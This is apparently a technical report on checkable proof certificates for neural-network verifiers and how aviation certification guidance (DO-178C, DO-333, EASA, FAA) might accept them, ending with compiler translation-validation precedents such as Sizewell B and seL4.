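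The checker failed to find a contradiction at only 77 of the leaves. Isac and colleagues' claim of success in almost all cases is fair if one counts leaves, but an applicant needs every leaf in the tree to pass, and 97 of the 113 certificates (86%) met that standard. Most of the other 16 had only a few failed leaves, and one had many.

The likely cause is rounding, because Marabou computes with floating-point numbers. Isac and colleagues gave the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver of a type that typically uses sound arithmetic. It took under 20 seconds per leaf to show that none had a solution. The verdicts were therefore right, but the multipliers were wrong. An applicant could repair certificates in the same way, but cvc5 would then join the trusted base. To avoid this, Isac and colleagues suggest having the second solver write its own proof and insert it into the tree.

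The 5.7% overhead may understate how much proof production slows Marabou. Several of its routines for tightening bounds could not yet produce proofs, so the researchers switched them off for the experiments, and the figure does not appear to include the resulting slowdown. Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search, ran as usual but produced no proof.

### Making certificates smaller

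Memory was a bigger obstacle than time. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original method ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with 16 GB of memory and a five-hour limit. On the queries that every method solved, the average proof contained about 302,000 vectors. Each vector has one entry per equation, or roughly 600 entries for a network with 300 ReLUs, though many are zero.

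Their remedy works backwards from each leaf. The verifier keeps the lemmas that supplied the bounds used in the leaf's combination, along with all the lemmas those depend on, and deletes the rest. A second step uses slack in the contradiction to remove more lemmas. For example, if the total at a leaf is −2 and a lemma accounts for −1 of it, the verifier can drop that lemma because the remaining −1 is still a contradiction. The minimiser does not add to the trusted base, because a bug in it could only make a valid certificate fail the check.

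The table gives averages for the variant that Isac and colleagues consider the best. Arrows run from the original method to the minimised one.

| Benchmark | Activation functions per network | Proof vectors | Checking time (seconds) | Verification time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66.4 → 8.2 | 266 → 288 |
| Safety certificates for control systems (cersyve) | 65 to 198 | 163,592 → 51,493 | 13.8 → 2.8 | 87 → 105 |
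| Handwritten digits (CORA) | 1,750 | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 | 1,278 → 1,406 |
| Wine classification (MaxLeaky) | 112 | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 → 1.9 | 61 → 60 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| Text classification (SafeNLP) | 128 | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 → 1.0 | 14.7 → 15.9 |

Overall, proofs shrank by 37% to 82% and checking time fell by 30% to 88%, while verification typically took 7% to 20% longer. The memory savings mattered more than the extra time. The first step alone raised the number of ACAS Xu "holds" verdicts from 82 to 107 and eliminated the memory failures, though 29 queries ran out of time. For the CORA network, checking the proofs before minimisation took longer than verification, contrary to the common assumption that checking a proof is always faster than finding it.

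The researchers chose their benchmarks partly for feasibility, including every annual competition benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou "reasonably scales". The largest network had seven layers of 250 ReLUs.

### Picid and a standard format

Only checkers written for Marabou can read its certificates, which have their own format. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format for solvers such as cvc5, so an existing program called Carcara can check them. Carcara uses arbitrary-precision numbers instead of floating-point ones and was not written for neural networks. Both facts help an applicant who has to show that the verifier and the checker have no common cause of error.

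Picid converts Marabou's vectors because Alethe requires a multiplier for every inequality as well as every equation. In the worked example, the active leaf's vector (−1, 1, −1, 1) leaves the sum a1 − a2 + k − y. The conversion adds a multiplier of 1 for each of the four bounds that the checker would otherwise look up. Writing proofs in this form increased Marabou's average verification time for "holds" verdicts by 18% to 60%.

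Picid more than recovers this time by learning from its own proofs. Suppose the verifier has made twenty splits on the way to a leaf, but the contradiction there depends on only three. Picid records that those three choices cannot occur together and skips every other part of the search that contains them. It solved queries with "holds" verdicts 2.3 to 5 times faster than Marabou on average, or 4 to 10.2 times faster with 16 processor cores.

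When Marabou computes a vector that fails its own sanity check, Picid writes a "hole" into the proof, which is a step marked as unproven. Carcara then reports that the rest of the proof is correct but the hole remains. The table shows the outcomes for the 16-core version's "holds" verdicts.

| Benchmark | "Holds" verdicts | Proof accepted | Proof with holes | Proof rejected | Checking ran out of time or memory | No proof written |
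|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| cersyve | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST_FC) | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of the proofs were valid. That is correct for the 532 proofs that Carcara finished checking, of which it accepted 527. An applicant would instead count all 598 verdicts, and only 88% of those have an accepted proof. The largest group without one is the 54 queries that Picid settled during preprocessing, which still produces no proof. This gap also affects the other queries, because preprocessing turns the network and property into the equations at the root of the tree, and a certificate that starts from those equations cannot show that they represent the network and property correctly.

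The cersyve results are the best evidence so far that the proposal can work as intended. On one query, Marabou found a counterexample but Picid returned "holds". The proof for this false verdict had a hole, so an applicant who insisted on complete proofs would have rejected it. The hole also narrowed down where in the search the error might have occurred. In two more cases, Carcara rejected the proofs outright. These are three cases from a benchmark of 20 queries, but the errors arose in a working verifier and were not planted.

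Picid's results on ACAS Xu are less encouraging. NeuralSAT, which the researchers ran for comparison, answered all 180 queries and returned "holds" on 135. If those verdicts are right, Picid produced accepted certificates for 98, or 73%, of the properties that hold. The 2022 experiment produced complete certificates for 97 queries, but it used a different time limit and a less exacting check than Carcara's. Picid was limited to 90 minutes per query, whereas an applicant with one network to certify could let the verifier run for weeks. The proofs were also slow to check. Carcara, on a single thread, took an average of 1,014 seconds for each ACAS Xu proof from the 16-core version of Picid.

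### Certificates from faster verifiers

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are much faster than Marabou because they rely mainly on bound propagation, which passes ranges of values from layer to layer, and run Simplex rarely or not at all. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), obtained certificates from both verifiers by recording much less.

Their format, called an activation pattern tree proof (APTP), lists only the splits that lead to each leaf. For the worked example, the certificate would restate the query and list two cases, one with h1 inactive and one with h1 active. It would contain no multipliers or weights, and the checker would read the weights from the network file. The certificate is a short, human-readable text file that any verifier that splits on neuron phases can write.

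The checker, APTPchecker, has to find the contradictions itself. For each leaf, it constructs a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each 0-or-1 variable stands for a ReLU whose phase is still open. APTPchecker passes the program to Gurobi, which determines whether the constraints have a solution. In the worked example, Gurobi would have to account for both phases of h2, because the verifier never split on it.

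So the checker repeats part of the search, sometimes a large part. In NeuralSAT's certificates, the median query left 545 ReLUs open. If a verifier proves a property by bound propagation without any splits, its certificate is a single leaf with no conditions, which contributes nothing, and Gurobi has to prove everything from the beginning.

APTPchecker has about 800 lines of Python, while the verifiers have around 20,000 lines each. But the trusted base also includes Gurobi, a large program that Marabou's developers suspected of contributing to Marabou's false verdicts. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* assumes that the solver is correct and suggests running several solvers to guard against errors. Picid's developers object that Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic, so the check has the same weakness as NeuralSAT. An authority that took Pothon's view of shared components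 would also object to any verifier that calls Gurobi, because the checker calls it too.

In return, APTP handles far more queries. Duong and colleagues selected 400 image-classifier queries for which the property holds, 25 for each of 16 networks, and allowed 1,000 seconds for verification and checking together. NeuralSAT and APTPchecker completed 363 of them. Marabou and its checker completed 70, only one of which involved a convolutional network. In tests with two configurations each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, APTPchecker confirmed 93.7% to 99.4% of the certificates.

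α,β-CROWN's certificates had a median of 180 leaves with 179 open ReLUs, while NeuralSAT's had 36 leaves with 545. A verifier that splits more often produces a longer certificate but leaves less work for Gurobi. Marabou's Farkas certificates are the extreme case, because they leave no search to the checker.

The Picid tests on ACAS Xu produced the opposite ranking. NeuralSAT produced certificates for only 80 of its 135 "holds" verdicts, and its checker confirmed 58 of them. Duong and colleagues had excluded ACAS Xu from their tests because verifiers can solve those networks without splitting on neurons, which is when an APTP certificate is least useful.

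### What a bound-propagation certificate would need

Bound propagation can in principle produce Farkas certificates. If the claim in the worked example is changed to y < 0.8, the looser constraints are enough to prove it, because they limit y to at most 0.75. The multipliers are 1 for y − 0.8 ≥ 0, 1 for the output equation, 1 for (x + 1)/2 − h1 ≥ 0, and one half each for h2 ≥ 0 and h2 − x + 0.5 ≥ 0. The weighted sum is −0.05, a contradiction, so the proof needs neither a split nor Gurobi.

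The difficult part is the inequality h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2, which is true only because x lies between −1 and 1. The checker therefore needs a rule that derives it from those bounds. In a deep network, the bounds on each neuron's input depend on similar inequalities for the layer before, and each needs its own proof. A verifier that recomputes the bounds after each split would have to prove many of these inequalities again. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* and *PICID* leave this kind of reasoning to future work, and *PICID* calls such methods "intrinsically complex to prove".

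Another possible way to reach larger networks is abstraction, which means verifying a simpler network chosen so that the result carries over to the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* proposes a certificate in two parts. An existing verifier would prove the property for the simpler network, and a new kind of proof would show that the simplification is sound. The first part could use the tools described above. The paper presents the second part as preliminary work, so an applicant cannot yet rely on it.

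### The largest networks with checked certificates

The table compares the largest networks for each kind of certificate. The parameter counts for the first two rows follow from the layer sizes and the 784 pixels of a standard digit image.

| Kind of certificate | What checks it | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|
| Alethe proof from Picid | Carcara, with arbitrary-precision arithmetic | 1,024 ReLUs, about 400,000 parameters |
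| Minimised Marabou proof | Marabou's own checker | 1,750 ReLUs, about 575,000 parameters |
| APTP from NeuralSAT | APTPchecker with Gurobi | 3,920 neurons in one network, 1.7 million parameters in another |
| None | Nothing | 138 million parameters |

Picid's results combine its largest network with a network half its size, so most of the accepted proofs may have come from the smaller one. The APTP figures are firmer. NeuralSAT and APTPchecker left only 14 of the 200 queries about fully connected networks unfinished, and 23 of the 200 about convolutional ones. Each network had 25 queries, so the tools must have completed at least two on every network, including the largest.

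The largest classifier that α,β-CROWN verified in the 2026 competition therefore has about 80 times as many parameters as the largest network with a checked APTP certificate, and about 240 times as many as the largest with a checked Farkas certificate. Parameter counts exaggerate the gap somewhat, because difficulty depends more on how many ReLUs could be in either phase, and a query about tiny changes to one image may leave most of them fixed in one phase. The gap also exists within a single tool. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* lists Marabou as an entrant on the image-classification benchmarks CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but none of these experiments ran its proof-producing version on either benchmark.

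Architecture, as well as size, limits the networks that premise 5 covers. Picid supports only ReLU. Marabou's other proof-producing version also handles other piecewise-linear functions, such as leaky ReLU and max pooling. APTPchecker supports fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks but not yet residual ones, in which some connections skip layers. None of them supports tanh or vision transformers, which account for three of the five SoundnessBench networks on which verifiers returned false verdicts. The other two used average pooling, which is linear and so should be easy to express as equations. An applicant whose network uses tanh or a transformer currently has no certificate to check, although the verifiers' record of false verdicts suggests that certificates are most needed for these networks.

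An applicant can, however, design a network with certification in mind. Farkas certificates are feasible for a collision-avoidance network with a few hundred ReLUs, though some of its properties will need more time and memory than the researchers allowed. The applicant also needs certificates only for the final version of the network. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* suggests using the fastest verification method during development, then switching to one that produces proofs that are easier to check once every property has been verified.

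## What aviation guidance asks of a formal proof

Qualification gives an authority reason to trust the checker, but the authority must also accept a mathematical proof as the right kind of evidence. Denney and Pai separate these questions in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*. DO-330 covers whether a tool faithfully carries out its method, while DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, covers whether the result supports the claim the applicant bases on it.

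DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as a possible "alternate method" and left the applicant to convince the authority, according to Joyce (2011) in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*. Airbus earned credit this way on the A380, apparently with some difficulty. RTCA and EUROCAE then assigned formal methods to a subgroup with members from Airbus, Rockwell Collins, NASA, the FAA and EASA, among others. Joyce was also a member, and his talk describes the draft supplement that became DO-333.

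### The conditions on the method

DO-333 sets three conditions on a formal analysis. The notation must have a mathematically defined syntax and semantics, so that each statement has exactly one meaning. The applicant must justify the claim that the method is sound and must state and justify every assumption.

When someone translates a requirement from English into a formal notation, review or analysis must also show that the formal statement is a "conservative representation" of the original, meaning that whatever is true of the representation is also true of the thing it represents. Joyce's example is a system that switches electrical power on and off in response to three inputs, x, y and z. An engineer simplifies the model by leaving out y. If the simplified model implies that the power stays off after z until the next x, it is not conservative, because in the real system y can intervene.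 A model without that implication is safe to use, though less can be proved from it.

Verifiers replace a ReLU with looser linear constraints, which are conservative in this sense because they allow everything a real ReLU can do. However, the bounds that auto_LiRPA computed for overlapping pooling windows were not conservative.

The soundness condition applies to the method, and Cofer, another member of the subgroup, stresses that it does not apply to the tool. He says the typical evidence of a method's soundness is peer-reviewed academic papers. The committee left the correctness of the tool to tool qualification because it did not want to "raise the bar" for formal methods. Joyce is less strict about the division and includes software tools among the things whose soundness matters. But the draft he quotes supports Cofer, since it applies DO-178's tool qualification guidance to any tool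 used in the analysis.

The false verdicts on SoundnessBench show why this division matters. Bound propagation is a sound method with a published literature, so an applicant using α,β-CROWN could have met the soundness condition while the tool was returning false "holds" verdicts. Qualification was the only remaining safeguard against that fault. SobolBox uses an unsound method, so it fails the condition no matter how carefully its developer programs it.

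Certificates reduce what the applicant has to justify. If the case for compliance rests on the checker's acceptance of the certificate, the applicant needs a soundness argument for the checker's method rather than the verifier's, and for Marabou's certificates that argument is short.

If the checker accepts a certificate, no counterexample to the property exists. Suppose there were one. Running the network on it would give every neuron a value, and these values would satisfy the network's equations, the condition on the inputs and the negation of the property. At each branching point in the tree, the values put the ReLU in one phase or the other, so they would also satisfy all the constraints at one of the leaves. But the checker has combined that leaf's constraints into an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 0.1, so no values can satisfy them all.

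Each lemma rule on the checker's fixed list needs its own short justification from the shape of the ReLU.

This argument uses only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, that suitable multipliers rule out a solution. The harder half, that such multipliers exist whenever there is no solution, affects whether a verifier can write a certificate but not whether an accepted certificate is correct. An applicant who relied on α,β-CROWN directly would instead have to justify every bounding technique the tool used in the run.

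The argument does assume exact arithmetic, which Carcara can supply. With APTPchecker, the applicant would have to justify Gurobi's search and rounding as well.

### What an accepted certificate leaves open

The table applies DO-333's requirements to a certificate for a network property. The "written proof" is an argument like the one above that covers every rule the checker uses.

| Demand | Does the checker meet it? | Does a written proof of the rules meet it? | Work left for the applicant |
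|---|---|---|---|
| The notation has one defined meaning | No | Only for the network as a mathematical function | Show that the network file describes that function |
| The method is sound | No | Yes | Confirm that the checker uses only the proved rules |
| Assumptions are stated and justified | No | It states those of the method | State the rest and justify them all for this system |
| The formal property represents the requirement conservatively | No | No | Expert review |
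| The network complies with the formal property | Yes | No | None, once the checker is qualified |
| The requirements leave no behaviour unexamined | No | No | A complete set of properties, or other evidence |
| The result holds for the executable code | No | No | Tests, or evidence that each translation preserves the property |

Linear constraints have a standard mathematical meaning, so the notation problem comes from ONNX, which describes operations such as convolution informally. An applicant can avoid most of this problem by using few types of layer and defining each one in writing. For a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs, about a page of definitions should be enough.

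Some assumptions come from the method, such as exact arithmetic, and others concern the aircraft, such as the claim that the sensors never deliver a value outside the stated intervals. Denney and Pai describe three levels of scrutiny for the axioms behind a proof. Engineers can assume that an axiom is valid, inspect it, or test it against an executable model. Testing suits networks well because an applicant could run the network on many inputs and confirm that the recorded values satisfy the equations at the root of the certificate. This would probably expose a wrong description of a layer, though it would not prove that the equations are right.

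Denney and Pai also object that safety cases usually cite only a formal tool's result, so nobody can examine the reasoning or assumptions behind it. They used AutoCert, a program that analyses source code, to check the claim that the autopilot code of an unmanned aircraft called Swift correctly computes the aileron control variable during descent. AutoCert records the axioms and proofs it uses, and the researchers' software turned that record into a structured argument that a reviewer can inspect.

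They describe such an argument as generally consisting of formalisation, repeated decomposition and a solution for each remaining piece. A Marabou certificate already has this form, with splits as the decomposition and Farkas vectors as the solutions. Even if nobody reads the whole certificate, an auditor could pick a leaf at random and redo its arithmetic.

The conservative-representation test gives a reviewer something definite to check. If the engineers decide that "straight ahead" means within 3 degrees of the nose, an interval of 5 degrees either side is conservative and an interval of 1 degree is not. The draft supplement warns that this review becomes difficult when the formal statement is too far from the English. Five intervals on five measurements are easy to review, but for a camera-based system, nobody knows how to write "a runway is visible" as intervals on pixel values. The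 usual benchmark property, that small changes to one image leave the answer unchanged, is much weaker than the requirement.

### When a proof replaces tests

DO-178C distinguishes several descriptions of the same software, which AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* lists in order. High-level requirements define what the complete software must do. Engineers refine these into low-level requirements for its parts, write source code from the low-level requirements and the architecture, and compile it into executable object code. Verification compares each description with the one before it. According to Joyce, reviews and analyses conventionally cover everything up to the source code, and tests cover the object code.

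Testing is also meant to expose unintended functions. Applicants measure structural coverage, the extent to which the tests exercise the code, and explain any gaps. A gap may come from a missing test, a missing requirement, dead code or an unintended function.

A proof that the code satisfies a requirement reveals nothing of this kind, because code can satisfy every stated requirement and still do something else. The draft supplement therefore requires conventional structural coverage if an applicant uses any testing to show that the object code complies. The subgroup concluded that applicants could practically establish a component's coverage by formal methods or by testing, but not by a combination. Joyce worried that applicants without a formal substitute for coverage might do almost as much testing as before.

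DO-333 offers a formal substitute to applicants who rely on proof for a component. They must show that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flow or dead code.

An applicant who uses a certificate to replace only some simulated encounters is proposing the mixture that the subgroup thought impractical, so conventional coverage would still apply. For a network, that coverage would take almost no effort to achieve and would have almost no value. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

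An authority would have to look for unintended behaviour in some other way, and the demand for a complete set of requirements seems the most useful starting point. A certificate for the "clear of conflict" property, for example, does not cover an intruder approaching from the side. The applicant would need properties that together constrain the output across the whole range of inputs.

Most networks have no such specification, because engineers train them on examples when they cannot write one. A network that replaces an existing algorithm is an exception. The applicant could try to prove that the network's output stays within a stated distance of the algorithm's output on every permitted input. This would be much harder to prove than the benchmark properties, but it would leave much less behaviour unexamined.

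The applicant must address object code separately. The draft allows an applicant to analyse the object code using a formal model of it. If the proof concerns source code, the applicant must show that compilation preserves the property, and a proved compiler such as CompCert is an obvious candidate for this. A network certificate concerns an earlier artefact, an exchange file that somebody must convert into source code or load into an inference program before the network can run on the aircraft. The applicant has to account for each of those translations.

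According to Joyce, one of the supplement's key ideas is that some testing is always necessary, even with the most comprehensive use of formal methods. AdaCore, a vendor, still presents reduced testing as a normal use of the supplement, and one it expects authorities to accept. In its scenario, the developer writes the low-level requirements as contracts in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language, and claims credit for a formal analysis that replaces some of the tests.

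### Credit in the NASA case studies

*DO-333 Case Studies*, by Cofer and Miller, works out in more detail what credit an applicant might claim. NASA commissioned the study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012 to help both applicants and authorities. It applies three kinds of formal method (theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation) to a flight guidance system with two channels. Abstract interpretation computes a safe overestimate of the values a program can produce, and is closely related to bound propagation in neural network verifiers.

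In the model-checking case from Cofer's 2015 talk, engineers designed the system's mode logic as a Simulink and Stateflow diagram and used a model checker to prove statements such as "exactly one mode is active". They received certification credit for design objectives that a reviewer would normally check by reading, namely that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones and are accurate and consistent. Joyce's statement that the supplement applies only where formal analysis replaces some testing therefore looks too narrow.

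The case suggests a modest and fairly secure claim for a network certificate. If the authority treats the trained network as part of the design and the safety property as a high-level requirement, the certificate shows that the design complies with the requirement. The object code must still be tested, and the problems with coverage and compilation do not affect the claim. No published case shows an authority accepting this claim for a network, and an authority might reasonably object that millions of trained weights are not a requirement in any sense the committee intended.

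The case studies are also illustrations. Cofer and Miller state that the studies do not represent a complete certification effort. They are meant to show evidence that "could be used" to satisfy DO-178C's verification objectives, and no authority had to rule on that evidence. The studies are a good guide to how people who helped write DO-333 understand it, but only indirect evidence of what an authority would decide.

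### EASA's position on neural networks

DO-333 was written for software that engineers derive from requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that a neural network's intended behaviour emerges from training data, and that nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Bezzecchi and the two co-authors work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins. They say EASA wants guidance in place before it approves applications, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects.

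EASA's main text is its concept paper on machine learning, whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the paper contains a rule on tools that resembles the proposal for certificates. Under objective LM-03, the applicant must identify the software and hardware used for training, but needs to qualify them only when claiming certification credit for the training process. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on that environment, and it concentrates on the finished network. EASA is therefore already willing to let a large program go unqualified if the applicant verifies what the program produced.

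The guidance is less settled on formal methods. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the formal analysis of networks among the emerging methods "being explored" as means of compliance. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, which covers a joint project with Collins Aerospace, reports that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, for a set of objectives in the concept paper. But its discussion is generic and recommends no specific method or tool, so an applicant can cite it to support proving a property, but not to support a particular verifier or checker.

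The clearest statement on checked output comes from a September 2026 paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in Kuala Lumpur. In it, EASA (2026) wrote that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". It said organisations that rely on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is the same principle as in section 12.2.1, stated here by an authority in a discussion of AI.

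The statement concerns AI-based tools that approved organisations use, whereas a neural network verifier is usually a conventional program that analyses AI. But it would be odd for EASA to apply a stricter rule to a conventional tool than to an AI-based one. The word "may" also leaves the decision to the rules of each aviation domain, and a conference paper is not binding. The paper does not mention formal methods or proofs, so it is unclear whether a checker's acceptance amounts to full and independent verification.

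EASA is preparing binding rules on AI trustworthiness. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act and build on Issue 02 of the concept paper. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

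In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. An applicant in late 2026 is therefore working with guidance that EASA is revising and rules that it has only proposed.

### The FAA and the joint standard

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance as guiding principles that do not yet prescribe detailed certification rules. Under these principles, applicants should use existing processes where these are adequate, start with less critical functions, and keep the network fixed after training. The first principle helps the proposal, because DO-330 and DO-333 are existing processes.

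For anything new, the FAA negotiates an "issue paper", which records how one applicant will show compliance on one matter. Collins Aerospace obtained one for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation, and Collins chose it as a level D trial because the pilot remains in control. As evidence, Bezzecchi and colleagues list a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results, but no formal proof. The case is still a useful precedent for procedure, since an applicant could also propose a certificate and a qualified checker through an issue paper.

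In meetings with industry, the FAA has also named six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence. A certificate is relevant to two of them: the model's behaviour inside its operating conditions, and its sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Verifiers prove properties of both kinds. The other four are precision against the modelling data, expected error, level of confidence and completeness of the data. No proof about the finished network will provide that evidence for these four, because they are largely statistical or concern the data itself.

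Both authorities want a common standard, which SAE and EUROCAE are writing together as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026, and EUROCAE opened the draft to public comment that month. By June 2026, the planned date had moved to the end of the year, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026.

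Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA likewise will not initially accept machine learning in level A or B items. This weakens the case for a small checker, because the TQL-4 burden that made one attractive does not arise at levels C and D. Until the authorities accept more critical networks, a checker will save work only when a verifier is changed or added.

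ED-324 may also change which tool rule applies. It adds a layer of machine-learning activities above DO-178C and leaves DO-178C unchanged. Confirming that a trained model meets its requirements belongs to the new layer. Section 12.2.1 of DO-178C exempts tools whose output is checked, but only within the processes DO-178C requires, so it would not automatically exempt a verifier whose "holds" verdict satisfies an ED-324 objective. EASA's September statement suggests that the agency would apply the same principle to the new layer. An applicant starting before ED-324 is published should have this confirmed in an FAA issue paper or the EASA equivalent, a certification review item.

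## Compilers and code generators whose output was checked

An applicant who asks an authority for that confirmation will want to cite precedents, and the oldest ones concern compilers. A compiler translates the source code that engineers write and review into the instructions a processor runs, so a compiler bug can put an error into software whose source code is correct. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) cites a test campaign that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers.

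*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed checking a compiler's output after every run, which it called translation validation, instead of proving once that the compiler always translates correctly. The paper argued that even a minor revision of the compiler means redoing the proof, which discourages developers from improving the compiler.

Pnueli and colleagues' design has two programs besides the compiler, an analyser and a "rudimentary proof checker". The analyser tries to prove that the compiled program correctly implements the source program. It writes a proof script if it succeeds, or produces a counterexample, a scenario in which the two programs behave differently, if it fails. The checker then examines the proof script and gives the final confirmation. They separated the checker from the analyser so that the checker could be very simple and almost "verifiable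 by inspection".

### What the validator proves after one compilation

Their example is a program with three statements in Signal, a language for systems that react to inputs step by step.

```
N := FB default (ZN - 1)
ZN := N $ 1
FB ^= when (ZN <= 1)
```

FB is the input, N is the output, and ZN, which starts at 1, is the previous value of N. The first statement sets N to the new input if there is one, and otherwise to ZN minus 1. The second defines ZN. The third lets the program take a new input exactly when ZN is 1 or less. The program therefore counts down from each input to 1 and then takes the next.

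The compiler turns this into a loop in C. Each pass through the loop does five things:

1. Set h2 to true if ZN ≤ 1, and to false otherwise.
2. If h2 is true, read a new input into FB.
3. If h2 is true, set N to FB. Otherwise set N to ZN − 1.
4. Write N.
5. Copy N into ZN.

With the inputs 3 and 5, the first five passes go as follows.

| Pass | ZN at the start | Input read | N written |
|---|---|---|---|
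| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | none | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | none | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | none | 4 |

The three Signal statements hold at the same time, but the C program runs its steps in order and passes through intermediate states that have no meaning in Signal. The analyser therefore compares the two programs once per pass, just before step 5. If the C program skipped the reading in step 2, the analyser treats FB as absent, even though the C variable still contains the old input.

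The validator uses induction to cover every pass and every input. It proves that the C program starts in a state the Signal program allows, and that each further pass takes it from one allowed state to another. It needs only two cases. If ZN ≤ 1, the program has read an input and N equals FB. If ZN > 1, it has read nothing and N equals ZN − 1. Both cases satisfy the first and third statements. They also satisfy the second, because step 5 of the previous pass stored the previous value of N in ZN.

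If a compiler bug changed the test in step 1 to ZN < 1, the program would write 0 on its first pass without reading anything, because ZN starts at 1. The Signal program requires an input at that point, so the proof would fail, and the analyser could report the first pass as a counterexample.

The analyser can complete this proof without human help only because it is designed for the way this particular code generator arranges its loops. Pnueli and colleagues say that each compiler needs a validator tailored to it. If a new compiler version arranged its loops differently, the analyser might fail to find a proof. This would inconvenience the engineers but would not let a wrong translation through. Likewise, if a verifier uses a new bounding technique, the checker may be unable to process its certificates and will then reject them.

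### Sizewell B

Nuclear engineers compared compiled code with its source before the technique had this name. The Sizewell B power station in England has a computer-based protection system that shuts down the reactor when conditions reach safety limits. Pavey and Winsborrow, who worked for the operator, Nuclear Electric, saw the translation tools as a possible source of errors. *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* (Pavey and Winsborrow, 1993) describes a highly automated way to show that the binary code in the system's memory chips was equivalent to the source code. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System Software* (Ward, 1993) covers the other half of the argument, the analysis of the source code itself, and cites the comparison.

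This is the only one of the older cases in which a safety regulator clearly had to decide. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament in 1991 that the nuclear installations inspectorate would not consent to running the software until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case. Hansard also records that the inspectorate was still assessing that case in December 1992. The station has generated electricity since 1995, so the inspectorate must have accepted a case that covered the software.

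The regulator was judging the whole safety case for Sizewell B, so it is unclear how much weight it gave to the operator's check of the compiler's output. The reactor also has a secondary protection system that uses no computer (mentioned in Hansard as early as 1989), so an undetected compiler error would not have left it unprotected. An applicant can cite Sizewell B as a case where a regulator approved a system whose operator had checked the compiler's output, but it does not show that the check alone would have been enough.

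### The binary check of seL4

The most detailed technical record comes from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Earlier research had proved that its C source code, about 9,500 lines, meets its specification. Sewell and colleagues extended the result to the 11,736 machine instructions that gcc, a standard compiler, produced from that code, without modifying gcc or having to trust it.

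One of the researchers' small examples is a C function that averages two whole numbers by computing (i + j) / 2. The compiler turns it into three instructions: add the two numbers, shift the sum one binary place to the right, and return. A tool called a decompiler uses a formal model of the ARM processor to work out what these instructions do, and proves that its description is accurate. For each function in the kernel, their software then uses a logic solver to check whether any input could make the C code and the instructions behave differently. The averaging function has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible pairs of inputs, and the solver has to prove by reasoning that the code and the instructions behave the same for all of them.

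That answer has the same form as a "holds" verdict and raises the same question of trust. The seL4 check relies on two solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR. Sewell (2014), in *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C*, acknowledged that relying on highly optimised solvers "raises a question of correctness", although he was confident of the result. He set out to repeat the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a more dependable proof tool, but reported that even his worked example was incomplete. The seL4 check also achieved only part of the separation that Pnueli and colleagues recommended, because the proof search and the proof checker share some code and the checker trusts one preparatory step without repeating it.

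The results depended on how aggressively the compiler optimised the code.

| | Optimisation level 1 | Optimisation level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions to compare | 260 | 225 |
| Proved equivalent | 234 | 145 |
| Proof attempted but not found | 0 | 18 |
| Aborted | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

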